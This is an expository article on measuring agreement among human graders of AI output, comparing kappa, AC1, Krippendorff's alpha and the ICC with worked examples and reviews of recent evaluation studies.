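One view treats disagreement between scorers as error around a correct label. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony points out that if two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. He also describes an investment firm that gave all its analysts the same financial data on a company. They were supposed to use the same methods, yet the valuations of any two analysts differed by 44% on average. A client of that firm would not welcome the spread as a diversity of perspectives. Much of machine learning has made the same assumption. Several people label an item, the majority label becomes the "gold" answer, and the minority's labels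 are discarded.

Other researchers treat disagreement as information. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argue in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that items often have no single correct label, and that disagreement can reveal an unclear item or poorly defined categories. Barbara Plank, in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that somebody is wrong. Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile (2023) call for a "perspectivist turn", in which researchers keep the individual labels and use them to train and test models.

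The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sibony defines noise as *unwanted* variability and says that variability is sometimes desirable, and perspectivists know that annotators get tired and click the wrong box. They mainly disagree about what to assume when nobody knows whether a correct answer exists. Averaging by default can erase the answers of a minority with a good reason for them. Keeping every answer avoids this but can preserve a lot of mistakes.

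When analysts score usefulness, whether to treat a difference between their scores as information or error by default depends on the kind of difference. A difference specific to one item is information if it reflects what the analysts need. Slips and day-to-day inconsistency are always errors. Differences in severity fall in between, because a lenient analyst's 8 and a severe analyst's 7 may express the same opinion.

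Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people who answered the same political question months apart gave replies that looked random. A majority vote can turn such replies into a gold label, and a perspectivist dataset can preserve them as somebody's point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this problem matters less where one output is clearly better than another. It seems most likely to matter when an analyst rates the usefulness of a memo on a subject they never work on.

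### Guidelines for one view or for many

An organisation can decide in advance which kind of disagreement it wants. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two types of guidelines. *Prescriptive* guidelines set out one view, which graders must apply whether or not they share it. *Descriptive* guidelines encourage graders to use their own judgement, so the scores work like a survey of opinion.

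*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) illustrates the choice with content moderation. A platform that wants to remove hate speech has to apply one policy to everybody, so it needs prescriptive guidelines with a precise definition. A researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful can define the term loosely and leave the rest to each person's judgment.

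For an AI critique of a research report, a prescriptive question might be "Could this point change the cost-effectiveness estimate by at least 10%, and is it missing from the report?" A descriptive one might be "Would this critique help you in your work?" If two analysts disagree on the prescriptive question, at least one has made an error or the guideline has a gap, whereas disagreement on the descriptive question is part of the result. Husain's single expert fits prescriptive guidelines better than descriptive ones.

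Röttger and colleagues advise people who build datasets to choose explicitly between having graders apply a policy and having them give their own views, and to document the choice. Much grading of AI output does neither. A form with the single line "Rate the usefulness from 1 to 5" doesn't tell graders which to do, so one analyst will guess what the head of research would think and another will report a personal view. Nobody can then tell whether a difference between their scores is an error. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly say that if people have different values, it may make sense to build models that serve them differently, but if they read the question differently, the organisation should fix the question.

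### When several answers are reasonable

Even a grader with a clear role may reasonably consider more than one rating correct for the same item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy*. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they studied how it affects tests of AI judges, which are language models that grade outputs in place of people, when the rating form allows only one answer. The usual test collects several human ratings per item, combines them into one gold label, and favours the judge that best matches these labels.

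When eight analysts have to say whether a memo is useful, three might answer "yes" and five "no". The form records the same split whether all five are certain that the memo is useless to them, or four of them thought "yes" was just as defensible and happened to tick "no". But the share of analysts who would accept "yes" is 37.5% in the first case and 87.5% in the second.

Guerdan and colleagues express this as O = Fθ, where θ is the share of graders who hold each possible set of acceptable answers, F is the chance that a grader with a given set picks each answer from it, and O is the share of picks that the organisation sees. A yes-or-no question has three possible sets (only "yes", only "no", or both) but just two observed shares, so many different values of θ fit the same result. Guerdan and colleagues prove that O reveals θ only if every grader finds exactly one answer acceptable. With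 800 analysts instead of eight, the organisation would therefore know very precisely that 37.5% ticked "yes", but still not know which value of θ produced that share.

The usual test can mislead an organisation choosing an AI judge. A model may agree with people about which answers are reasonable but settle close cases differently, ticking "yes" where they tick "no". The test counts each of those cases as a mistake. It may therefore rank this model below one that settles close cases as people do but is worse at identifying which answers are reasonable.

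To see how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues had nine commercial language models rate items from 11 existing rating tasks, on properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each model rated the items both by choosing one answer and by choosing every answer that could reasonably apply. The researchers ranked the models by various measures of agreement with people, and then by how well they did two practical jobs, deciding which outputs to filter out and estimating how common a property was among the outputs.

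The models varied widely in how they decided close cases. On the fluency of summaries, the chance that a model that chose "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53. Judges selected with tests based on single choices sometimes performed worse, by up to 31%, than those selected with the full sets of acceptable answers. In an example on the code page for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the best judge ranked fourth in the standard test. On one task about whether one sentence follows from another, however, the same model ranked first on a standard agreement measure and in the practical job.

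The experiment's main weakness is that the existing datasets recorded only one answer per person for each item, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted another. They tried a range of rates based on the models' behaviour, and the losses grew as the assumed rate rose. The 31% figure therefore shows how bad the problem can get under plausible conditions, not how bad it usually is. The models are also old now, but a stronger model would face the same difficulty because the data would still not show which other answers people would have accepted.

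Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the indeterminacy where possible, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Where it remains, graders can tick every answer they consider reasonable. The organisation then sets a threshold, such as counting a memo as useful if more than half the graders accept "yes". Under that rule, the memo fails in the first version of the story and passes in the second. Not every item needs both kinds of answer, since about 100 items with both were enough to correct the remaining single choices fairly well. Ticking several boxes may be easier than struggling to choose between yes and no, but it probably takes longer on a scale with many options.

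## How agreement between graders is measured

Suppose analysts A and B read the same 100 AI critiques and independently decide which ones are useful. They both pick the same 10, A alone picks another 10, B alone picks another 5, and neither picks the remaining 75. They give the same verdict on 85 critiques, so their raw agreement is 85%.

Raw agreement is easy to compute and understand. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, James (2026) considers it a useful baseline but warns that it can overestimate reliability, especially when one category is much more common than the others. Here, both analysts reject most critiques, so they would often agree by chance. A picks 20% of the critiques and B picks 15%. If each picked at random at those rates, both would pick a given critique 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time and both would reject it 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the time, for a total of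 71% agreement.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For A and B, kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29 = 0.48. Agreement could exceed the chance level by at most 29 percentage points, and the analysts exceeded it by 14. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Using chance agreement as a baseline doesn't imply that either analyst guessed.

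The correction can be large in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared the verdicts of 21 language models with human labels on MT-Bench, a widely used test for AI judges. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every model, and 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48, as it does for A and B. Many studies never make the correction. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure at all. (Caban chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so this is not an estimate for the whole field.)

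### Kappa depends on how many items are useful

The organisation now switches to a better AI model, and the same two analysts grade 100 of its critiques.

| | Both pick | Only A picks | Only B picks | Neither picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| New model | 45 | 10 | 5 | 40 |

The analysts again disagree about 15 critiques, so raw agreement is still 85%. But useful critiques are now more common, so A picks 55% of the critiques and B picks 50%. This lowers chance agreement to 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 50% and raises kappa to 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

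The share of items that belong to a category is its *prevalence*, and kappa tends to be low when prevalence is close to 0% or 100%. Gwet (2008) derives a formula for this effect in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Suppose each critique is either useful or not, and two graders each judge 90% of them correctly, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of the critiques whatever the prevalence. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.64 if half the critiques are useful, but only 0.39 if 10% are.

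It is debatable whether this is a defect. If 10 critiques in 100 are useful, a grader with 90% accuracy picks 9 of those 10 and also 9 of the 90 useless ones, so half of the picks are wrong. The low kappa reflects how poorly these picks identify useful critiques, despite the grader's high accuracy. Kappas from batches with very different prevalence are not comparable, however. GiveWell's reviewers, for example, picked a much larger share of the critiques on water than of those on malnutrition, so if two equally careful pairs of reviewers had each graded one topic, the pair grading malnutrition would probably have had the lower kappa.

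With two categories, balanced labels put chance agreement at 50%, the lowest it can be when both graders split their labels in the same proportions. A raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.70. *Reliability without Validity* says instead that balanced labels raise chance agreement, and it attributes the large gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench to this effect. But the best model in the study had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511, which implies chance agreement of about 69%, so if both figures describe the same labels, the labels can't have been balanced.

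A simple way to make the prevalence problem visible is to compute agreement on "useful" alone:

agreement on "useful" = 2 × both pick / (2 × both pick + only A picks + only B picks)

For the old model this is 20 / 35 = 57%, meaning that 57% of the two analysts' combined picks were also picked by the other analyst. For the new model it is 90 / 105 = 86%. Agreement on "not useful" is 91% for the old model and 84% for the new one. So the analysts agreed very well about which of the old model's critiques to throw away, but much less about which to keep. The 57% is the most important figure for an organisation that wants to find the few good critiques in a long list.

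This figure isn't corrected for chance either. Random picks at the same rates would produce 17% agreement on "useful" for the old model and 52% for the new one, so it helps to print those numbers next to the observed ones. The same approach works with more graders and categories. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends always checking how much each category contributes to kappa.

### Does Gwet's AC1 solve the problem?

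The statistician Kilem Gwet considers kappa's behaviour at extreme prevalence a flaw and proposed a different coefficient, AC1. In one of his examples, two raters classify 125 people as having or not having a trait. Both say yes for 118 people, one rater alone says yes for 5, the other alone for 2, and they never both say no. They agree on 94.4% of the people, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet finds counterintuitive.

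He argues as follows:

1. Agreement can only be due to chance if at least one rater guessed.
2. A guess is like a coin flip, so if someone guessed, the two raters agree half the time.
3. Nobody knows how often raters guess. But coin flips would split the answers evenly, so if nearly all the answers are the same, there was probably little guessing.
4. The share of items with a guess can therefore be approximated by 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the two raters put in the category. This is 1 if p is 50% and 0 if p is 0% or 100%.

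AC1 uses half of that share, 2p(1 − p), as the chance agreement in the formula for kappa. For the old model's critiques, p is 17.5% and chance agreement is 29%, so AC1 is (0.85 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) = 0.79. For the new model's critiques, p is 52.5%, chance agreement is 50% and AC1 is 0.70. The analysts' agreement therefore appears higher on the old model's critiques when measured by AC1, but higher on the new model's when measured by kappa.

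Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2p(1 − p) is also the probability that two independent raters *disagree*, which makes it a strange thing to subtract from observed agreement. It also means that AC1 can be high even when the raters' picks never overlap. If two analysts each pick 10 critiques out of 100 and never pick the same one, they agree on 80% of the critiques, the lowest agreement possible with that many picks. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. If A and B had chosen their 20 and 15 picks from the old model's critiques at random, AC1 would have been about 0.59, so the observed 0.79 is less impressive than it looks.

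Gwet's own example can be read the same way. Seven people got a no from at least one rater, and the raters disagreed about all seven. If the purpose was to find the people without the trait, a coefficient near zero describes the raters' agreement fairly.

Two steps in the derivation are also hard to accept for grades of usefulness. Gwet assumes that a rater who doesn't guess is correct, so two confident raters can never disagree. But confident analysts who do different work often disagree about usefulness. Gwet justifies the approximation in the fourth step only for traits that are very rare or very common. It fails for the new model's critiques, where it implies that at least one analyst guessed on 99.75% of them, in which case A and B would have agreed about half the time rather than 85%.

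Gwet shows that AC1 is closer than competing coefficients to the "true" agreement when prevalence is extreme. However, as Vach and Gerke note, he defines true agreement within the same framework he used to derive AC1, so the result is not surprising.

Researchers handle this dispute differently. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its test sets deliberately contain unequal proportions of each label. It reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two categories. In that case PABAK equals 2 × raw agreement − 1, or 0.70 for both batches above, so it adds no information to raw agreement. *ragR* (2026), which describes software for testing AI systems that answer from retrieved documents, reports both kappa and AC1 and notes that kappa is undefined if both graders give every item the same label. When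 two analysts answer a yes-or-no question, the best solution is to publish the four counts, because readers can compute any of these coefficients from them.

### Scales: when a near miss should count for something

Cohen's kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. That makes sense for unordered categories, but it discards information from a rating scale. Weighted kappa compares the average size of the disagreements with the size expected by chance:

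weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

With linear weights, a two-point gap counts twice as much as a one-point gap. With quadratic weights it counts four times as much.

As an example, two pairs of analysts each grade 20 critiques from 1 (no use) to 3 (very useful). Every analyst gives ten 1s, six 2s and four 3s, and each pair agrees exactly on 14 critiques. The first pair's six disagreements are all by one point, while the second pair's are all between a 1 and a 3.

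| | All six gaps are one point | All six gaps are two points |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Linear weights | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The kappa of 0.75 uses a weight of 1 for a two-point gap and 0.25 for a one-point gap. The observed disagreement is 6 × 0.25 / 20 = 0.075. Pairing the same scores at random gives an expected disagreement of 0.305, so kappa is 1 − 0.075 / 0.305 = 0.75. Changing the weights changed kappa by 0.12 for the pair of graders with small gaps, so a kappa for a rating scale means little unless the report names the weights.

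Weighted kappa still has the prevalence problem. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests the extraction of legal issues from court judgments, graders gave the same score for the form of a summary 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart. Weighted kappa was still −0.11, because nearly all the scores fell in one category. In the same study, weighted kappa was 0.85 or 0.91, depending on the weights, for a count of the reasons for citing other cases, where the values were well spread.

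### Three or more analysts

Cohen's kappa works only for two graders. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, handles larger panels by counting the pairs of graders who agree. Three analysts form three pairs, so if two of them pick a critique and the third doesn't, one of the three pairs agrees.

Suppose three analysts grade ten critiques. One critique gets three picks, two get two picks, two get one pick and five get none. Agreement is 1 for each of the six unanimous critiques and 1/3 for each of the four split ones, for an average of 0.73. The analysts made 9 picks out of 30 verdicts, or 30%, so chance agreement is 0.30² + 0.70² = 0.58. Fleiss' kappa is (0.73 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.37 using the unrounded average.

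The formula requires the same number of scores for every item, but the scores can come from different people. This is convenient when three analysts from a large pool read each critique. Caban observes that such designs are common in tests of AI systems, and that many researchers apply Cohen's kappa to them even though its chance correction assumes the same two graders throughout.

Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Cohen's kappa computes chance agreement from each grader's own distribution of scores, while Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa pool all the graders' scores. Suppose a lenient analyst picks 70 of 100 critiques and a severe one picks 30, all of which the lenient analyst also picked. They agree on 60 critiques, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 and a Scott's pi of 0.20. Had each picked 50 and still agreed on 60, both coefficients would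 be 0.20. So at the same raw agreement, Cohen's kappa can be higher for two analysts who differ in severity. That is defensible if the organisation doesn't care about differences in severity, since the lenient analyst picked everything the severe one did, but it is misleading if analysts are supposed to be interchangeable.

### Krippendorff's alpha and missing scores

In a busy team, some analysts will not finish the list. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, allows for this. It works with any number of graders and several kinds of scale, and is built on disagreement rather than agreement:

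alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For the old model's critiques, observed disagreement is 15%. The analysts gave 200 verdicts, 35 of them "useful" and 165 "not useful". Two of these verdicts drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 35 × 165 / (200 × 199) = 29%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15 / 0.29 = 0.48.

Kappa was also 0.48, but alpha and kappa aren't always equal. James describes them as mathematically equivalent when two graders use unordered categories and no scores are missing, but this is only roughly true. Alpha pools everyone's scores, as Scott's pi does, and adds a small correction for sample size. For the lenient and the severe analyst above, alpha is 0.20 and Cohen's kappa is 0.31.

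Here is how alpha works with gaps in the data:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique 1 | useful | useful | – |
| Critique 2 | not useful | useful | not useful |
| Critique 3 | – | not useful | not useful |
| Critique 4 | not useful | – | – |

Critique 4 drops out because it has only one score, with nothing to compare it to. That leaves seven scores, three "useful" and four "not useful". The analysts disagree only on critique 2, where two of the three pairs of scores differ. Each critique counts in proportion to its number of scores, so observed disagreement is (2/3 × 3) / 7 = 0.29. Expected disagreement is 2 × 3 × 4 / (7 × 6) = 0.57, and alpha is 0.50. Cohen's kappa for A and B could have used only the two critiques they both graded.

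Alpha doesn't correct for scores that are not missing at random. If analysts skip the critiques they find hardest to judge, alpha measures agreement only on the easier ones.

For a rating scale, the analyst measures how far apart two scores are, for example by the squared difference, instead of only whether they match. With squared differences, the pair of graders in the weighted kappa example who differed by one point on six items gets an alpha of 0.76, almost the same as its quadratic weighted kappa.

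### Numerical scores and the intraclass correlation

When analysts score outputs from 1 to 10, exact matches are rare and less interesting. A better question is how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the outputs. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) answers it by splitting the variance of the scores, in line with the score model in the previous section, into parts for outputs, graders and everything else:

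ICC for one grader = output variance / (output variance + grader variance + residual variance)

Here, the residual contains both item-specific differences and day-to-day inconsistency.

Suppose three analysts score four outputs:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Analyst B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Analyst C | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
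| Average | 2.33 | 4.33 | 6.33 | 8.33 | 5.33 |

The variance of the four output averages is 6.67, and the variance of the three analysts' averages is 2.33. The residual variance is zero, because B is always exactly one point above A, and C is always exactly two points above B. The ICC is therefore 6.67 / (6.67 + 2.33) = 0.74. (With real data the residual also inflates the variance of the averages, so software subtracts that part first.)

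This version measures *absolute agreement*, meaning whether the analysts give the same numbers. The *consistency* version leaves the grader variance out of the denominator and gives 6.67 / 6.67 = 1.0. An ordinary correlation between any two of these analysts would also be 1.0, even though A and C are three points apart on every output.

Both values are correct, and which one matters depends on how the organisation uses the scores. If all three analysts score every output and the organisation wants to pick the best one, C's leniency doesn't matter and consistency is the right measure. If every output that gets a 6 goes to the head of research, C's leniency matters a great deal, because output 2 passes if C grades it and fails if A or B does.

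Now suppose C prefers output 3 to output 4 and scores them 10 and 8. Both versions of the ICC fall, consistency to 0.87 and absolute agreement to 0.66, because this is a real difference of opinion about the outputs.

The ICC has its own version of the prevalence problem, because it falls when the outputs are more alike, even if the analysts differ by just as much. If the outputs had been one point apart instead of two, with A giving 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the others as far above A as before, the ICC for absolute agreement would have been 0.42. A low ICC can therefore mean that the graders are poor or that the outputs are all about equally good.

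### Which ICC

Shrout and Fleiss (1979) described six forms of the ICC in *Intraclass correlations*, and McGraw and Wong added more in 1996. Koo and Li (2016) count ten in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. Choosing among them depends mostly on three questions.

If the same analysts score every output, a two-way model can separate differences in the analysts' severity from the residual variance. If each output has its own random set of analysts, a low score could come from a severe analyst or a weak output, with no way to tell which, so a one-way model combines grader and residual variance.

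*Does severity matter?* If so, the two-way model should measure absolute agreement, and otherwise consistency.

The form of the agreement measure depends on whether the organisation will use one analyst's score or an average. The average form divides the grader and residual variance by the number of graders, because individual quirks partly cancel out when scores are averaged.

For the original scores in the table, the answers are:

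| Form | Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | One analyst | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | ICC(1,1), ICC(1,k) | ICC(1), ICC(k) | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | ICC(2,1), ICC(2,k) | ICC(A,1), ICC(A,k) | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Two-way, consistency | ICC(3,1), ICC(3,k) | ICC(C,1), ICC(C,k) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A "random" model treats the three analysts as a sample of people who might have graded the outputs, while a "mixed" model treats them as fixed, meaning they are the only graders of interest. Shrout and Fleiss paired absolute agreement with the random model and consistency with the mixed one, but McGraw and Wong treated the choice of model as separate from the choice between absolute agreement and consistency. The random model suits an organisation that wants to know what the rest of the team would think, because the analysts are then a sample of that team.

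Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest computing all three single-score versions as a practical shortcut. If they are nearly equal, there is no systematic difference between the graders. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, as it is here, the graders differ systematically and the one-way figure is misleading.

A panel can easily be made to look good by choosing which agreement statistic to report. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), reviewers from eight institutions scored AI-generated research. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.443, but ICC(3,k) was in the range often labelled excellent. The paper explains that alpha counts differences in severity as disagreement and ICC(3,k) does not, and concludes that the reviewers must have agreed strongly about which systems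 were better. But ICC(3,k) also describes the panel's *average*, while alpha describes individual scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, ten reviewers whose single-score consistency is only 0.40 would reach 0.87 as a group. A high ICC(3,k) shows that the panel's average ranking is stable, but the individual reviewers may still disagree a lot.

Scores can remain unreliable even after averaging. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three experts rated AI responses about mental health. For boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the ICC was 0.087 for one expert and 0.223 for the average of three, and alpha was −0.203. The paper interprets negative values as a sign that when one expert scored high, the others scored low. But a constant gap between experts can also make alpha negative. If one expert gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close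 to −1 even though neither had ranked any response above another.

### How precise the coefficients are

A coefficient from a sample of outputs is an estimate. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about 0.26 to 0.71 for the old model's 100 critiques and 0.56 to 0.84 for the new model's critiques. These intervals overlap. Most teams will grade fewer than 100 critiques twice, so their intervals will usually be wider.

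The bootstrap is a more general method that works for alpha as well as kappa. A computer draws 100 critiques at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, recalculates the coefficient, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap also avoids the variance formula that researchers usually apply to Fleiss' kappa. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that this formula is invalid for confidence intervals, although packages including SPSS have implemented it.

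Drawing new samples of critiques shows how much the result depends on the critiques, but not how much it depends on A and B. If the organisation wants to know how well any two of its analysts would agree, adding a third and fourth analyst would help, but having A and B grade a thousand more critiques wouldn't help much.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The most common scale for interpreting a kappa such as 0.48 comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. In 1977 they labelled kappas up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and above that almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary. On this scale A and B have moderate agreement on the old model's critiques and substantial agreement on the new model's. The confidence interval for the old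 model runs from fair to substantial.

Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. Under them, researchers can rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw tentative conclusions from 0.667 upwards, but should discard anything lower. For the ICC, Koo and Li call values from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, while *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* counts anything from 0.60 as good, so either label fits the 0.74 in the example.

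No fixed cut-off works for every task, because the coefficients also depend on factors other than the graders, such as the number of categories. Two graders who each classify 85% of items correctly, and whose errors are spread evenly over the other categories, will have a kappa of 0.49 if there are two equally common categories and 0.66 if there are five. Vach and Gerke add that nobody should apply Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. Doing so would change the label for A and B's agreement from moderate to substantial, even though their verdicts had not changed.

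It makes more sense to set the threshold according to what the scores will be used to decide. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory tests, 0.70 for scores of safety and bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system. These numbers are still a matter of judgment. An organisation choosing which critiques to read first can accept a kappa of 0.48, since a wrong choice wastes a few minutes.

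A high agreement threshold could even do harm when analysts score usefulness. Only three of the eight analysts need the search tool, so agreement is low although every score is right, and discarding the data would hide those three analysts' need for it.

### High agreement on the wrong thing

No agreement coefficient can establish validity, which is whether the scores measure what they are meant to measure. If neither grader A nor grader B checks for invented evidence, like the focus groups in one of GiveWell's critiques, and both score critiques containing it as well sourced, their kappa can be 1.0 even though their scores are wrong.

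*Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on AI in education, makes the same point about annotators who share a misconception. They can label students' engagement very consistently and still overlook students who engage quietly, and an AI system trained on their labels will overlook those students too. The paper also suggests that agreement is more informative when graders have different backgrounds, since they are less likely to overlook the same things. So a kappa of 0.6 between a water specialist and a health economist may be better evidence than 0.8 between two analysts who trained together.

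Even a perfectly repeatable score can be invalid. Caban cites a review of ten benchmarks for AI agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking test. Anyone who applied the test's rules would get the same 38%, but that score doesn't measure skill at booking flights.

Evidence of validity has to come from outside the panel. To check correctness, someone can look up the cited sources. To check usefulness, the organisation can see a few months later whether the critiques that analysts called useful led to a correction, a new question for a grantee or a changed estimate. For this reason, *SPHERE* (2025), a template for documenting evaluations of human-AI systems, treats reliability and validity as separate questions.

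### Choosing a measure and reporting it

| Kind of score | Who grades | Measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, or unordered categories | The same two analysts | Cohen's kappa, with agreement on each category | Low when nearly all items fall in one category |
| Yes or no, or unordered categories | Three or more per item, always the same number | Fleiss' kappa | Same problem, and it hides who is severe |
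| Ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | The same two analysts | Weighted kappa | Depends on the weights |
| Any of these, with missing scores | Any number | Krippendorff's alpha with a suitable distance | Counts severity as disagreement |
| Numerical score | The same analysts for every item | Two-way ICC | Absolute agreement or consistency, one grader or an average |
| Numerical score | Different analysts for each item | One-way ICC | Can't separate severity from other differences |
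| Checklist | Any number | Kappa or alpha for each question, ICC for the total | Disagreements can cancel out in the total |
| Choice between two outputs | Any number | Kappa or alpha | Randomise which output comes first |

There is no sharp boundary between an ordered scale and a numerical score. Caban prefers alpha whenever three or more graders score every item on a scale, and the ICC only when there are two graders. For a panel of analysts, the ICC has the advantage that its variance components show how much of the disagreement comes from some analysts grading more harshly than others.

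A report on agreement should state:

- how many items and graders there were, how the organisation chose them, and whether the graders worked independently
- who graded which items, and how many scores are missing and why
- the exact question and scale
- raw agreement and the distribution of scores, including each grader's average
- the coefficient in full, with the weights for weighted kappa, the distance for alpha, or the model, type and definition for the ICC
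- a confidence interval and how it was calculated
- whether the figures date from before or after the graders discussed their scores.

Reporting the agreement between A and B takes only a few lines: "Two analysts independently graded the same 100 critiques, a random sample of the old model's output, as useful or not useful for their own work. Both marked the same 10 as useful, A alone marked another 10, B alone marked another 5, and neither marked the remaining 75. Raw agreement was 85%, agreement on 'useful' was 57%, and Cohen's kappa was 0.48 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.71). No scores were missing, and the analysts had not discussed the critiques."

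## How far graders of AI output disagree

In March 2026 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a study of how well experts agree about AI-written research reports. The institute hired five experts through the freelance platform Upwork, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Two experts worked independently on each of 200 computer science research questions. For each question, an expert spent 45 to 50 minutes reading reports by three AI systems and giving them gold, silver and bronze medals according to personal preference, with ties allowed. Three reports form three pairs, so the two experts' preferences can be compared on 600 pairs in all.

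The two experts gave the same verdict in 55% of the comparisons. Each comparison had three possible outcomes (the first report is better, the second is better, or they tie), so people choosing at random might have agreed only a third of the time. Even so, Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, could be at most about 0.33.

When one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner, it counted as a disagreement. According to a footnote, agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit. Half credit can't produce that figure, because the experts disagreed in 45% of the comparisons, and half credit for all of those would raise agreement to only 77.5%. Full credit would fit, and would mean that the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of the comparisons and that only one of them called a tie in another 28%. If the researchers instead left out the comparisons with a single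 tie, the experts chose opposite winners in about 11%. On either reading, opposite winners were fairly rare, and it was more common for one expert to call a tie where the other saw a difference.

### Why the percentages are hard to compare

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* lists the agreement between experts in earlier tests of AI research tools. In all of these tests, people said which output they preferred. Agreement was 68% for OpenScholar, 68.4% for DeepResearch Bench and 84% for ResearchQA. For DeepResearchGym, the paper lists a kappa of 0.87 instead of a percentage.

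The Allen Institute's verdicts give an agreement rate of either 55% or 82.9%, depending on the rule for ties, and the second figure is almost the same as ResearchQA's. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the Allen Institute hired worse graders. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 84% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.68 if graders had to name a winner, or about 0.76 if ties were as common as wins for either side. A kappa of 0.87 would require raw agreement of 91% to 94%.

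The studies also graded different outputs. The Allen Institute compared six systems, several similar in quality, while OpenScholar and ResearchQA each compared three. DeepResearchGym compared seven and its agreement wasn't low, so comparing more systems doesn't necessarily mean low agreement.

### Judging one criticism at a time

GiveWell's reviewers picked the critiques worth pursuing from lists. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied a similar task on a much larger scale in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They split human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 criticisms, which 45 scientists from matching fields graded. The scientists first decided whether the main point of a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If so, they rated it significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant,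 they also judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient. The work took 469 hours, or about seven minutes per rating, compared with roughly four minutes per critique in GiveWell's pilot.

A second scientist independently graded 27 of the papers, so 908 criticisms have two verdicts on correctness. The chance agreement in this table follows from the published agreement and kappa:

| Question | Criticisms | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
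|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 80% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 42% | 0.31 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 86% | 0.12 |

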